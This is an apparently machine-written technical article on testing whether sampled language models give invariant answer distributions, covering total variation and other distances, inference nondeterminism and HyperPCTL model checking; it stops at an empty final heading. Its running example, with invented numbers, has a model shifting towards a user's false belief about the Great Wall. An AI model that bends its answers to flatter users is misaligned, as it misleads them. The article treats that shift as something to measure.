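# Invariance between output distributions of sampled language models

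## Why can a sampled model's answers not simply be required to be equal?

Invariance requires that a given change to the input not change a system's output. For a language model, the change is usually to a detail of the prompt that shouldn't matter, such as the user's own opinion on a factual question. Testers check ordinary software for invariance by comparing its outputs for the two inputs. But language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Comparing one reply to each prompt can therefore fail a model that has the same distribution of replies for both, or pass one that doesn't.

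### How a model draws an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for the Qwen models has 151,643 tokens, according to *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026). Given the text so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token on the list. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, by making each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The serving software draws one token from it, appends that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end.

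Several settings change how a model samples each token. Temperature divides the logits before softmax. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have about 0.99 and 0.01 at temperature 0.5, and 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 2. As the temperature falls towards zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, and engineers use "temperature 0" to mean greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Top-k truncation keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Price and colleagues give a recommended k of 20 for Qwen, which rules out more than 151,000 tokens at every step.

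The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. The answer distribution M(·|x) gives the probability of every possible answer to a prompt x under stated sampling settings. The settings must be stated because the same model has different answer distributions at temperatures 0.5 and 1.

Each individual long answer has a tiny probability. Even if one token has probability 0.99 at every step, the 1,000-token text made of those tokens comes up only about once in 23,000 draws, so two sampled essays will practically never match word for word. A check of long answers therefore usually sorts texts into a few classes, and the probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts in it.

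A small example with three classes will serve throughout. Prompt x asks whether the model agrees that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and asks for "agree", "disagree" or "unsure". Prompt x′ is the same question with one sentence in front, in which the user claims to be fairly sure that it is. The user's belief has no bearing on what an astronaut can see, so a specification may list x and x′ as paired prompts, meaning two prompts that the model should treat alike. Suppose the answer distributions are as follows (the numbers are invented):

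| Prompt | agree | disagree | unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| x: the question alone | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| x′: the question with the user's opinion | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The stated opinion has tripled the probability of the wrong answer.

### What a pair of single answers can show

Consistent models can still give unequal answers when their answers are sampled. For example, a model might answer only "yes" or "no", and answer "yes" with probability 0.9 to each of two paired prompts. Two independent answers, one to each prompt, differ if they are "yes" and "no" or "no" and "yes", which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A tester who requires equal answers will therefore record a violation in 18% of trials, even though the output distribution is the same for both prompts.

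The same arithmetic applies to the Great Wall example. Two answers to x, which contains no opinion, differ 34% of the time, while an answer to x and an answer to x′ differ 48% of the time. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence that the opinion has an effect, and a single match is weak evidence that it doesn't.

Repeating the comparison and counting mismatches does not solve the problem, because the mismatch rate depends on both how spread out the answers are and how far they have moved. A model that answers "yes" with probability 0.5 to both prompts produces mismatches half the time, even though its distribution has not changed. A model whose probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.75 produces them only 27.5% of the time, so it looks more consistent despite the real change.

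Testers have three ways out. They can compare greedy answers, fix the random seed, or compare the answer distributions themselves.

### Comparing greedy answers

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, so a comparison takes only two runs. However, it shows only whether the most likely token at each step has stayed the same, not how much more likely it is than the alternatives. If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.51 to 0.99, the greedy answer is "yes" both times, even though people who use the model at temperature 1 see "no" fall from 49 replies in 100 to 1. If the probability instead falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the greedy answer changes to "no", though those users would hardly notice the difference. In the Great Wall example, greedy decoding returns "disagree" to both prompts, so the comparison misses the effect of the opinion.

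Greedy decoding may not produce the most likely kind of answer. Suppose a model's reply starts with "Disagree" with probability 0.4, "Agree" with probability 0.35, and "I" with probability 0.25, and that replies starting with "I" always continue as "I agree". Greedy decoding produces "Disagree", although 60% of sampled replies agree.

In practice, most servers also don't give the same text every time, even at temperature 0. The root cause is that computers round the numbers in a model's calculations to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A popular explanation held that the many parallel cores of a graphics chip (GPU) finish, and therefore add, in an unpredictable order.

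In September 2025 Horace He argued, in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, that this explanation misses the main cause. The GPU programs that do a model's arithmetic, known as kernels, generally give exactly the same result when they receive the same input in the same shape. But a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, so the shape changes with the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. The kernels add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The full set of requests determines the server's output, but each user sees only their own request and gets results that vary with the traffic.

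To measure the effect, He requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large Qwen model at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 different completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The remedy was a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, the kernels used one configuration for all matrix shapes, which made them about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. For attention, the step that combines information from earlier tokens, they split the text into pieces of a fixed size, so the load no longer affected how the text was divided. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate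 speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Rounding errors this small matter only where two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. The most likely token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and each time the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other. In 32-bit arithmetic, which needs roughly twice the memory and computation, no token changed. But one changed token is enough to change the rest of a reply. When they trained a model to widen narrow gaps between the top logits, the share of its replies to mathematics problems that differed between the two batch sizes fell from 53.8% to 38.1%.

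They also found that determinism can appear by accident. On one model, batching disturbed more than half of the steps at a text length of 256 tokens and none at 512. A tester who confirms that greedy answers repeat at one length therefore learns little about whether they repeat at another. A harmless rewording is most likely to change a greedy answer when the top candidate tokens are nearly tied, so greedy comparisons report differences most often in the cases where they are least reliable.

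Batch size is not the only culprit:

- *Caching.* Servers often store their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) traces differences to this reuse even when requests run one at a time.
- *Hardware.* The number and version of the GPUs also change responses, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The paper finds the problem worst in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.
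- *Division of the model.* Splitting the same model over a different number of GPUs alters the order of addition again. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* presents kernels that remove this source.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports results identical to the last bit when the chip, software, number format and division over GPUs stay the same, though changing the batch size could still alter them.

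By late 2026, anyone who runs their own server can turn on repeatable greedy answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used serving program, that builds on the Thinking Machines work. Its competitor vLLM has a similar mode, which vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels as beta and which may reduce speed. The slowdown is shrinking. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Chinese model that uses batch-invariant kernels throughout and reports minimal overhead, while *Detent* (2026) presents a system for batch-invariant serving at close to ordinary speed.

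Outside testers cannot request a greedy answer at all from some models on the big commercial services. Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature, top-k or top-p (a relative of top-k) on Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, and says temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. Anthropic's *Release notes* record the same restriction for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, and list it among the changes that can break older code on Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and requests for token probabilities when they call GPT-6 Astra.

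### Fixing the random seed

Sampling uses random numbers from a formula that starts from a chosen number, the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence of numbers, so sampling can be repeatable without greedy decoding. vLLM gives an example with a fixed seed at temperature 0.7. Its batch invariance setting must also be on, because the seed controls only the draw. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the rounding differences remain until the serving software removes them.

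A fixed seed lets an engineer reproduce a particular reply, which helps find faults, but it tests invariance for only one set of random numbers. Suppose the software answers "yes" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the probability of "yes". If that probability is 0.9 for one prompt and 0.8 for another, the answers differ only when the number falls between 0.8 and 0.9, so nine seeds in ten give the same answer to both prompts. Running both prompts with many shared seeds is a better test, but it amounts to estimating a difference between distributions.

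Support for seeds is also declining. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, marks the seed setting as deprecated and warns that it does not guarantee determinism. Cohere, a smaller provider, still offers a seed setting but warns that model updates may invalidate it.

### Comparing the answer distributions

The remaining option is to require that the distributions M(·|x) and M(·|x′) be equal. This handles the cases where the other two options fail. A model that answers "yes" with probability 0.9 to both prompts passes, however often its sampled answers differ, while a model whose probability of "yes" is 0.51 for x and 0.99 for x′ fails.

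Requiring exactly equal probabilities would still be too strict, because an extra sentence in the prompt changes the logits and nearly always shifts the probabilities slightly. The probabilities can also vary when the prompt stays the same, so a prompt compared with itself could fail a test for exact equality. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examined this variation across several GPUs, batch sizes and models. It was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, enough to affect the text at temperatures above zero. When Price and colleagues sent the same text repeatedly to five Qwen models, the returned probabilities varied whenever other requests shared the batch, and with one attention kernel they varied even when the query ran alone.

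The workable requirement is an invariance bound, which limits the distance between M(·|x) and M(·|x′) to at most a chosen tolerance ε. A common choice of distance is total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of answers. In the Great Wall example, this distance is 0.20, so the model passes with ε = 0.25 and fails with ε = 0.05.

Checking such a bound takes more work than comparing two strings. A single reply does not reveal the distribution, so the tester must estimate it from many replies, or from token probabilities where the provider supplies them, and accept a margin of error. The bound also does not measure whether the answers are true. A model that answers "agree" with probability 0.9 to both prompts satisfies it for every ε, even though the model is wrong about the Great Wall 90% of the time.

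## What does a bound on the distance between two answer distributions say?

Total variation distance (TV) has four equivalent definitions, each describing something different that a user or tester could observe. P denotes M(·|x), the distribution of the model's answers to the plain question, and Q denotes M(·|x′), the distribution of its answers when the user's opinion comes before the question.

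### Four ways to read total variation

The easiest definition to compute takes half the summed differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, with the sum running over all answers a.

In the Great Wall example, the opinion raises "agree" from 0.10 to 0.30, lowers "disagree" from 0.80 to 0.60, and leaves "unsure" at 0.10. The TV distance is the share of the probability that has moved, which here is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20 + 0) = 0.20. The sum is halved because it counts the moved probability twice, once at the answer it leaves and once at the answer it reaches.

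The previous section defined TV as the largest gap in probability on any one set of answers. That definition gives the same 0.20, which is the gap for "agree". This is probably the most useful reading for someone who deploys a model, because the set can be any kind of answer, such as wrong answers, rude answers, or answers that mention a competitor. If the TV is at most 0.05, the rate of each kind differs by at most five percentage points between the two prompts, even for kinds nobody thought to test for.

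A bound on the TV also limits how much a mean score can change. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025), a paper on data compression, includes the standard result that the mean of a score f changes by at most 2 × max|f| × TV. If scores lie between 0 and 1, subtracting ½ from each makes max|f| at most ½, so the mean changes by at most the TV. If a grader gives one point for "disagree" and none for anything else, the model's mean score would fall from 0.80 to 0.60, the largest drop a TV of 0.20 allows.

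The third definition uses a guessing game. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose between x and x′, draws one answer from the model, and shows it to a guesser who knows both distributions. The best strategy is to name the prompt that makes the answer more likely, and its error rate is (1 − TV)/2. In the example, the guesser says x′ after "agree", says x after "disagree", and picks at random after "unsure". The guesser is right 85% of the time when the prompt was x and 35% of the time when it was x′, so the error rate is 40%, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

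The guesser does much better with more answers to the same prompt, so a bound that looks strict for one answer may be loose for a user who asks for many. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich et al., 2026) gives the success rate after n independent answers as (1 + TVₙ)/2, where TVₙ is the distance between the distributions of whole lists of n answers. This distance is at least 1 − cⁿ, where c is the sum of √(P(a)Q(a)) over all answers (1 − c is the squared Hellinger distance). In the Great Wall example c is 0.966, so after 100 answers the guesser is right more than 98% of the time. TVₙ is also at most n × TV, so a bound of 0.001 on single answers keeps lists of 100 within 0.1 of each other.

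The last definition uses a coupling, which is a way of drawing two answers jointly so that each, taken alone, has its own correct distribution. Independent draws are one coupling, and with them the answers to x and x′ differ 48% of the time. A better one for the Great Wall example draws a whole number from 1 to 10:

| Number drawn | Answer to x | Answer to x′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | agree | agree |
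| 2 to 7 | disagree | disagree |
| 8 | unsure | unsure |
| 9 or 10 | disagree | agree |

Each column has the right probabilities, and the answers differ only 20% of the time. No coupling can make them differ less often. For any set A, the gap P(A) − Q(A) is at most the probability that the answer to x is in A while the answer to x′ is not. The two answers differ whenever that happens, so the probability that they differ is at least the largest such gap, which is the TV.

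The TV is thus the smallest possible chance that the two samples differ. Price and colleagues write that a distance of 0.01 means the two samples can be made identical with probability 0.99. In the example, one can think of the opinion as changing the answer for 20 users in 100. This assumes the pairing with the fewest mismatches, and a real server that uses the same random seed for both prompts may produce more.

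### What other distances add

Engineers who compare language models more often measure KL divergence. It averages the log-ratio of the two probabilities over answers drawn from the first distribution:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)).

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. In the Great Wall example, KL(P‖Q) is 0.12 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.16, using natural logarithms. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), bounds TV with either value. The smaller value gives a bound of 0.25, a little above the true TV of 0.20. TV cannot exceed 1, so Pinsker's bound gives no information once KL reaches 2. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), still gives a bound of 0.93 when KL is 2.

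There is no such limit in the other direction, because KL can be infinite when TV is tiny. Price and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads with probability ε and another that never does. The TV between them is ε, but the KL divergence from the first coin to the second is infinite, however small ε is, because only the first can land heads. Top-k truncation creates the same situation in language models. With k = 20, a token that is among the 20 most likely after x′ but comes 21st after x has probability zero only after x.

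Sampling also cannot establish that a KL divergence is small. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017) proved in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* that no number of samples can distinguish equal distributions from ones that are far apart in KL. An answer with a probability of one in a trillion, which a tester would almost never see, can make the divergence infinite.

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinities by comparing each distribution with their average, R = (P + Q)/2:

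JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖R) + ½ KL(Q‖R).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. It measures how much information one answer carries about which prompt produced it. In the Great Wall example it is 0.033, or about 5% of the maximum. This is harder to interpret than a total variation distance (TV) because it doesn't correspond to a rate that users would notice. But it bounds the TV, which is at most √(2 JS), or 0.26 here. This follows from Pinsker's inequality and the fact that the TV between P and R, the average of P and Q, is half the TV between P and Q.

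Differential privacy uses a bound on ratios. Its aim is that a program which publishes statistics about a database should behave almost the same whether or not any one person's record is in it. The condition for every set A is

P(A) ≤ e^ε Q(A) + δ,

and the same with P and Q exchanged. Here ε limits a ratio, so it is not the ε of an invariance bound. When this ε is 0, the condition reduces to TV ≤ δ. When δ is 0, no answer may be more than e^ε times as likely after one prompt as after the other. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, use this strict version as an alternative to TV and show that it implies a TV of at most 1 − e^(−ε).

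A larger permitted ratio allows a smaller δ. In the Great Wall example, "agree" is three times as likely with the opinion, so with δ = 0 the permitted ratio must be at least 3. If the permitted ratio is only 2, δ must be at least 0.30 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.10.

The distances differ most when an answer is rare. Suppose x never leads to a certain dangerous answer and x′ leads to it once in 1,000 replies:

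| Measure | Great Wall prompts | A new answer once in 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.16 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.033 | 0.0003 |
| Largest ratio | 3 | infinite |

A limit on probability ratios would rule out the dangerous answer, which a TV bound of 0.05 would allow. However, a model also fails the ratio limit if truncation removes a harmless phrase after one prompt, and checking the limit takes many samples because the tester has to observe the rare answers.

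Training shows the same difference between KL and TV. In *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) fitted a single bell curve to data with a large hump and a small one. The curve that minimised KL stretched over both humps and the nearly empty space between them, while the curve that minimised TV stayed on the large hump. Ji and colleagues count this as an advantage because the small hump may be noise in the training data, but in a test of invariance it could contain the answers that matter most.

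Total variation distance (TV) is still the most natural choice for a general invariance bound. It is always finite, small truncation effects barely change it, and it directly limits how much the rate of any kind of answer can differ between the two distributions. Because a TV bound constrains rare answers only weakly, it makes sense to add a separate limit for the few kinds of answer that are dangerous.

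### Comparing strings, meanings or labels

The distance also depends on what counts as the same answer. A tester can compare exact token strings, group texts with the same meaning, or reduce each text to a label such as "agree". Grouping texts into broader classes can lower the TV distance but never raise it.

Take any set B of classes, and let A be the set of texts assigned to those classes. Under each distribution, B has the same probability as A, so the two distributions differ by the same amount on B as on A. The TV between texts is the largest difference over all sets of texts, including sets that contain only part of a class, so it is at least as large as the TV between classes.

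This is a case of the data-processing inequality. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, states it for rules that may be random, so it covers a second language model that judges each answer and samples its verdict. The inequality also holds for KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence, and bounds on the ratio of the two probabilities. But the rule must be the same for both prompts. If the judge reads the prompt along with the answer, the user's opinion may affect its verdict, and identical answers may get different labels.

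Suppose a model always replies "I disagree." to x and "I can see why you'd think so, but I disagree." to x′. The TV between the strings is 1, because no string occurs after both prompts, but the TV between the labels is 0, because both replies disagree. Whether the model should pass depends on the purpose of the specification. Comparing labels is enough if the purpose is to give users equally accurate answers about the Great Wall, but a company that wants to stop its model from flattering users would also need to compare tone.

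Answer distributions that fail the bound on labels always fail it on texts too, but passing on labels doesn't show that the texts are close. A poor choice of classes can hide the difference the tester is looking for. If the tester merges "agree" and "disagree" into "gives a definite answer", that class has probability 0.90 after both prompts and the distance falls from 0.20 to 0. Merging "disagree" and "unsure" keeps the distance at 0.20. Kontorovich notes that two classes are always enough to keep the full distance if one contains the answers that are more likely after x and the other contains the rest. But the tester would have to know which answers those are before collecting the data.

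Ignoring part of a reply, like merging classes, can reduce the measured distance but never increase it. For example, a tester who reads only a reasoning model's final answer will find a distance no larger than a tester who also reads the chain of thought. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* also states that the TV between the texts equals the TV between the labels if the rest of the text depends on the label in the same way after both prompts. In the Great Wall example, a model that chose its label first and then phrased it without regard to the user's opinion would have a TV of 0.20 for both the labels and the texts.

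Grouping by meaning lies between strings and labels, and it requires a judge to decide which texts mean the same. A judge that makes random mistakes makes the model look more consistent than it is. Suppose a judge sorts the Great Wall answers into "agree" and "other" and gets 10% of each wrong. The measured rate of "agree" is then 0.18 for x and 0.34 for x′, so the distance appears to be 0.16 instead of 0.20. (Kernel distances, which score how similar two texts are, avoid fixed classes altogether.)

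### How small differences per token add up

With access to token probabilities, a tester can compare the model's next-token distributions after the same partial answer, once with prompt x and once with x′. These differences are often tiny, but a long answer contains many of them. Ji and colleagues prove the following limit:

TV(P, Q) ≤ Σₜ E[TV(Pₜ, Qₜ)],

where Pₜ and Qₜ are the two next-token distributions at step t and E averages over partial answers drawn from P.

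This follows from a coupling that draws the two answers together, one token at a time, so that each pair of tokens differs as rarely as possible. As long as the two texts are the same, the chance that they differ at the next token is the TV between the next-token distributions. The chance that they ever differ is at most the sum of these chances, and the TV between the answer distributions is at most the chance that they ever differ.

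An average difference of 0.001 per token permits a distance of up to 0.5 over 500 tokens. The distance reaches 0.5 if the first token's distributions are 0.5 apart and the model then continues in the same way after both prompts. If instead the difference is at most 0.001 at every step, whatever partial answer precedes it, the two answers can be sampled jointly so that they are identical with a probability of at least 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. The distance is then at most about 0.39.

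One might hope for an exact formula that turns the per-token distances into the distance between whole answers. No such formula exists, because the same per-token distances can lead to very different totals. Imagine a model that writes 500 independent tokens, each either 0 or 1:

- *A telltale token.* After x the model never writes 1, and after x′ it writes 1 with probability 0.001. A single 1 gives the prompt away, and the distance over 500 tokens is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.39.
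- *Nearly fair coins.* The model writes 1 with probability 0.5005 after x and 0.4995 after x′. Each token is very weak evidence, and much of the evidence cancels out. The distance is at most √500 × 0.001, or 0.022.

The TV per token is 0.001 in both cases, so a formula that used only this number would give the same result for both. Kontorovich constructs such pairs for any length n, with a distance of 1/n per token. The distance between the full sequences is more than 0.63 for one pair and at most 1/√n for the other. The tokens of a real language model depend on each other, but independent tokens are a special case, so no such formula can work for language models in general either.

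For independent tokens, Avital and colleagues give a formula for the distance that is correct up to a constant factor. It uses the relative difference, (P(a) − Q(a))/(P(a) + Q(a)), for each possible value a of each token. The size of this difference is 1 for the telltale token, which occurs after only one of the prompts, and 0.001 for the nearly fair coins. Calculating the distance exactly is #P-hard even with two possible values per token, so no efficient method is known.

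KL divergence has an exact chain rule. The KL divergence between whole answers is the sum of the expected KL divergences at each token, and Price and colleagues give this as the main reason engineers have preferred it. Combined with Pinsker's inequality, the chain rule can also give a tighter bound on TV than summing the per-token TVs. For the nearly fair coins, KL is about 0.000002 per token and 0.001 in total, which bounds TV at 0.022, while the sum of the TVs gives only 0.5. For the telltale token, it does no better than the sum, because KL(P‖Q) is 0.5 in total, which bounds TV at 0.5, and KL(Q‖P) is infinite.

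Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves more like TV in this respect. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) checks numerically, on short binary sequences, how divergences between small parts bound the divergence between whole sequences. For KL, the divergence between whole sequences is at most the sum of the divergences between the parts, while for Jensen-Shannon and TV it is at most a constant multiple of that sum.

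These totals apply to exact texts. Grouping the answers by label cannot increase the distance, so if two sets of essays are 0.39 apart as strings, the opinions they express may be anywhere from 0 to 0.39 apart.

### Letting the bound depend on how similar the prompts are

An invariance bound treats every listed pair of prompts alike and makes no demand on any other pair. Dwork and colleagues proposed a graded version for decisions about people, such as which credit card offer a website shows to each visitor. They start with a function d(x, y) that measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, and require

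D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where M(x) is the distribution of outcomes for person x and D is a distance such as TV. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It applies equally well if x and y are prompts. An ordinary invariance bound is then the special case in which d is ε for paired prompts and 1 for all others, since a TV can never exceed 1.

Bounds on small changes add up, because TV obeys the triangle inequality. If each of ten successive rewordings moves the answer distribution by at most 0.02, all ten together move it by at most 0.20. A specification that bounds the distance only between each prompt and its nearest rewordings therefore allows larger drift between prompts several steps apart.

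The hard part is finding d. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the measure one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. For prompts, counting changed words won't work, because adding "not" to a question should often reverse the answer, while adding a long paragraph about the user's weekend shouldn't affect it. Someone has to judge which differences matter for the task, just as they must choose the pairs for an ordinary invariance bound.

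Another problem arises if the distance between prompts depends only on the task. The two Great Wall prompts pose the same task, so their distance would be 0, and the Lipschitz condition would require exactly equal answer distributions. As the previous section explained, that is too strict for a real model. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) compares the condition with a looser one, under which inputs at most ε apart must have outcomes at most δ apart. A Lipschitz condition with constant K, which allows outcomes to differ by up to K times the distance between inputs, implies the looser one with δ = Kε. The reverse is not true, because the looser condition allows outcomes to differ by up to δ even when the inputs differ only in a personal characteristic that doesn't affect the distance between them. Some tolerance of this kind is necessary when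 that characteristic is a user's opinion or name.

Dwork and colleagues also point out that a system can satisfy the condition by treating everyone the same, as a model would if it replied "unsure" to every prompt. They therefore look for the system that makes the fewest serious mistakes among those that satisfy the condition. For a language model, this means reporting accuracy along with invariance, and testing pairs of prompts that should get different answers.

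A tester needs to compare each pair of prompts separately, because differences can cancel out in an average over many prompts. Suppose the user's opinion raises the probability of "agree" from 0.4 to 0.6 on one question and lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4 on another. If the tester pools the answers to both questions, the rate of "agree" is 0.5 with and without the opinion, so the distance between the pooled distributions is 0. Dwork and colleagues make the same objection to *statistical parity*, which requires only that two groups of people have the same overall distribution of outcomes. A system can meet that requirement and still treat similar individuals very differently.

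### Choosing the tolerance

No value of ε is right for every specification, but the definitions of TV suggest how to choose one, most directly by the harm it would allow. If a million people state their opinion before asking a question, ε = 0.05 allows up to 50,000 more wrong answers than if they had left it out. That might be tolerable for a question about the Great Wall, but probably not for one about the dose of a medicine. The answer's usual rate matters too, because a rise of 0.05 is modest if 40% of answers are already wrong but makes errors six times as common if only 1% are.

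The serving software sets a lower limit on a useful ε. Price and colleagues ran the same small Qwen model on two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, and estimated a TV of 0.586 between the distributions of 500-token stories. When they recalculated the probabilities of the same texts with other batch sizes, the estimate changed to 0.363 or 0.423. If a tester ran x on one program and x′ on the other, the model would fail a tolerance of 0.05 on exact texts even if the two prompts were identical. A sensible first step is to compare x with itself under the conditions users will meet, and to set ε above the distance found. The lower limit for labels is the same or smaller, so a stricter tolerance may be possible for them.

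The tolerance should also match how people use the model. If one person will ask for 20 independent replies and the replies together must stay within 0.1, an ε of 0.005 for each reply is enough. If the specification sets a tolerance for each token instead, that tolerance has to shrink as answers get longer. Stricter tolerances require more samples to check.

A specification can also set more than one limit. For the Great Wall question, it could allow a TV of up to 0.05 between the labels and separately require that no insult be more than twice as likely when the user states an opinion. The first requirement keeps the probabilities of ordinary answers similar. The second rules out a hundredfold increase in an insult, from one reply in 10,000 to one in 100, which would add less than 0.01 to the TV.

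## How is such a bound written in a formal logic, and can it be model-checked?

Engineers who verify chips and network protocols write requirements in a formal logic so that a program called a model checker can determine whether a system meets them. The model checker calculates probabilities from a complete description of the system, so its result has no sampling error. Logics that can express an invariance bound have existed since 2018, and for a small system the check is routine arithmetic. Language models are hard to check because a complete description has to include every text they can write, and there are far too many to list.

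### Requirements that relate several runs

Most software requirements concern one run at a time. For example, a single run is enough to show that a program has divided by zero. But one reply that agrees with the user about the Great Wall doesn't show whether the user's opinion had any effect. Finding that out requires comparing replies to x with replies to x′.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named requirements of this kind *hyperproperties* in 2008, as Finkbeiner recounts in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025). An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs. The best-known example is noninterference, a computer security requirement from 1982 that the actions of a user with secret information not affect what an outsider observes. An invariance specification has the same form, with the user's opinion in place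 of the secret.

The early logics for hyperproperties had no probabilities. HyperLTL, from 2014, can express the requirement that any two runs with the same public input have the same public output. A sampled model would violate this requirement whenever two draws differed, even if both came from the same prompt. *Probabilistic noninterference* instead requires each public output to have the same probability whatever the secret input is.

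*HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) gives the example of a small program with a secret number h and a public output l. One thread counts h down to zero and then sets l to 2, while a second thread sets l to 1. Before each step, a fair coin decides which thread moves. The last assignment determines the output, so the output is 1 only if the second thread runs after the first has finished. When h is 0, the first thread has two steps, a test of whether h is above zero and the assignment, so the output is 1 with probability 1/4. Each unit of h adds another test and a subtraction. When h is 5, there are 12 steps, and the probability falls to 1/2¹², or 1/4096.

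Both outputs are possible for either secret, so a single run can't identify the secret with certainty. But the TV distance between the two output distributions is just under 0.25, so an attacker who can run the program repeatedly will soon tell the secrets apart.

PCTL, a standard logic for probabilistic systems, cannot express this requirement because it compares probabilities only with constants. A tester can write one formula that limits the probability of eventually reaching "agree" from x to at most 0.3, and another formula for x′, but cannot subtract one probability from the other. To guarantee with constants that the two probabilities are within 0.05 of each other, the tester would have to guess an interval of that width that contains both, and guess again for every question.

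### HyperPCTL

HyperPCTL describes a system as a Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each move adds a token. When the answer is finished, the chain stays in that state, which has a label such as "agree".

The logic extends PCTL in three ways:

- *Quantifiers over states.* ∀σ means "for every start state σ", and ∃σ means "for some start state σ".
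- *Indexed labels.* agree_σ refers to the run that started in σ, and agree_σ′ to the run that started in σ′.
- *Arithmetic.* A formula can add, subtract and multiply probabilities, and compare the result with another probability or with a constant.

Like PCTL, it also has operators for what happens next, what holds until something else happens, and what happens eventually (written ◇).

*Self-composition* gives meaning to a formula with two state variables by running two independent copies of the chain side by side. Each state of the combined chain is a pair of states, one from each copy, and the probability of a joint move is the product of the two copies' probabilities. If the copies start in the Great Wall prompts x and x′ and each whole answer counts as one move, the combined chain reaches (agree, agree) with probability 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, (agree, disagree) with 0.06 and (agree, unsure)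 with 0.01. These add up to 0.10, the probability that the first copy agrees.

A formula for invariance has to apply the probability operator P to each copy separately and then compare the two numbers. Because the copies are independent, applying P to the joint event "the two copies give different labels" gives the mismatch rate from the first section, 0.48 here, which is a poor measure of distance.

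Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour demonstrate the semantics on a small chain with the formula

∀σ ∀σ′. (init_σ ∧ init_σ′) ⇒ P(◇a_σ) = P(◇a_σ′).

The formula requires all start states, labelled init, to have the same probability of eventually reaching a state labelled a. The chain has two start states. From one, the probability is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44, where the product is the probability of a longer route. From the other, it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, so the chain satisfies the formula. If the 0.3 and 0.7 were 0.31 and 0.69, the second total would be 0.448 and the formula would fail. Exact equality is too strict to be useful for a language model, but the logic's arithmetic also allows a tolerance.

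The model-checking algorithm builds the combined chain and works through the formula from the innermost part outwards, marking the states where each part is true. It solves linear equations to find the probability of reaching a state with a given label. This probability is 1 in states that have the label and 0 in states that can never reach one that does. In every other state, it is the average of the next states' probabilities, weighted by the chance of moving to each. For a fixed formula, the running time is polynomial in the size of the chain. The combined chain grows exponentially with the number of quantifiers, but an invariance bound needs only two.

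### The invariance bound as a formula

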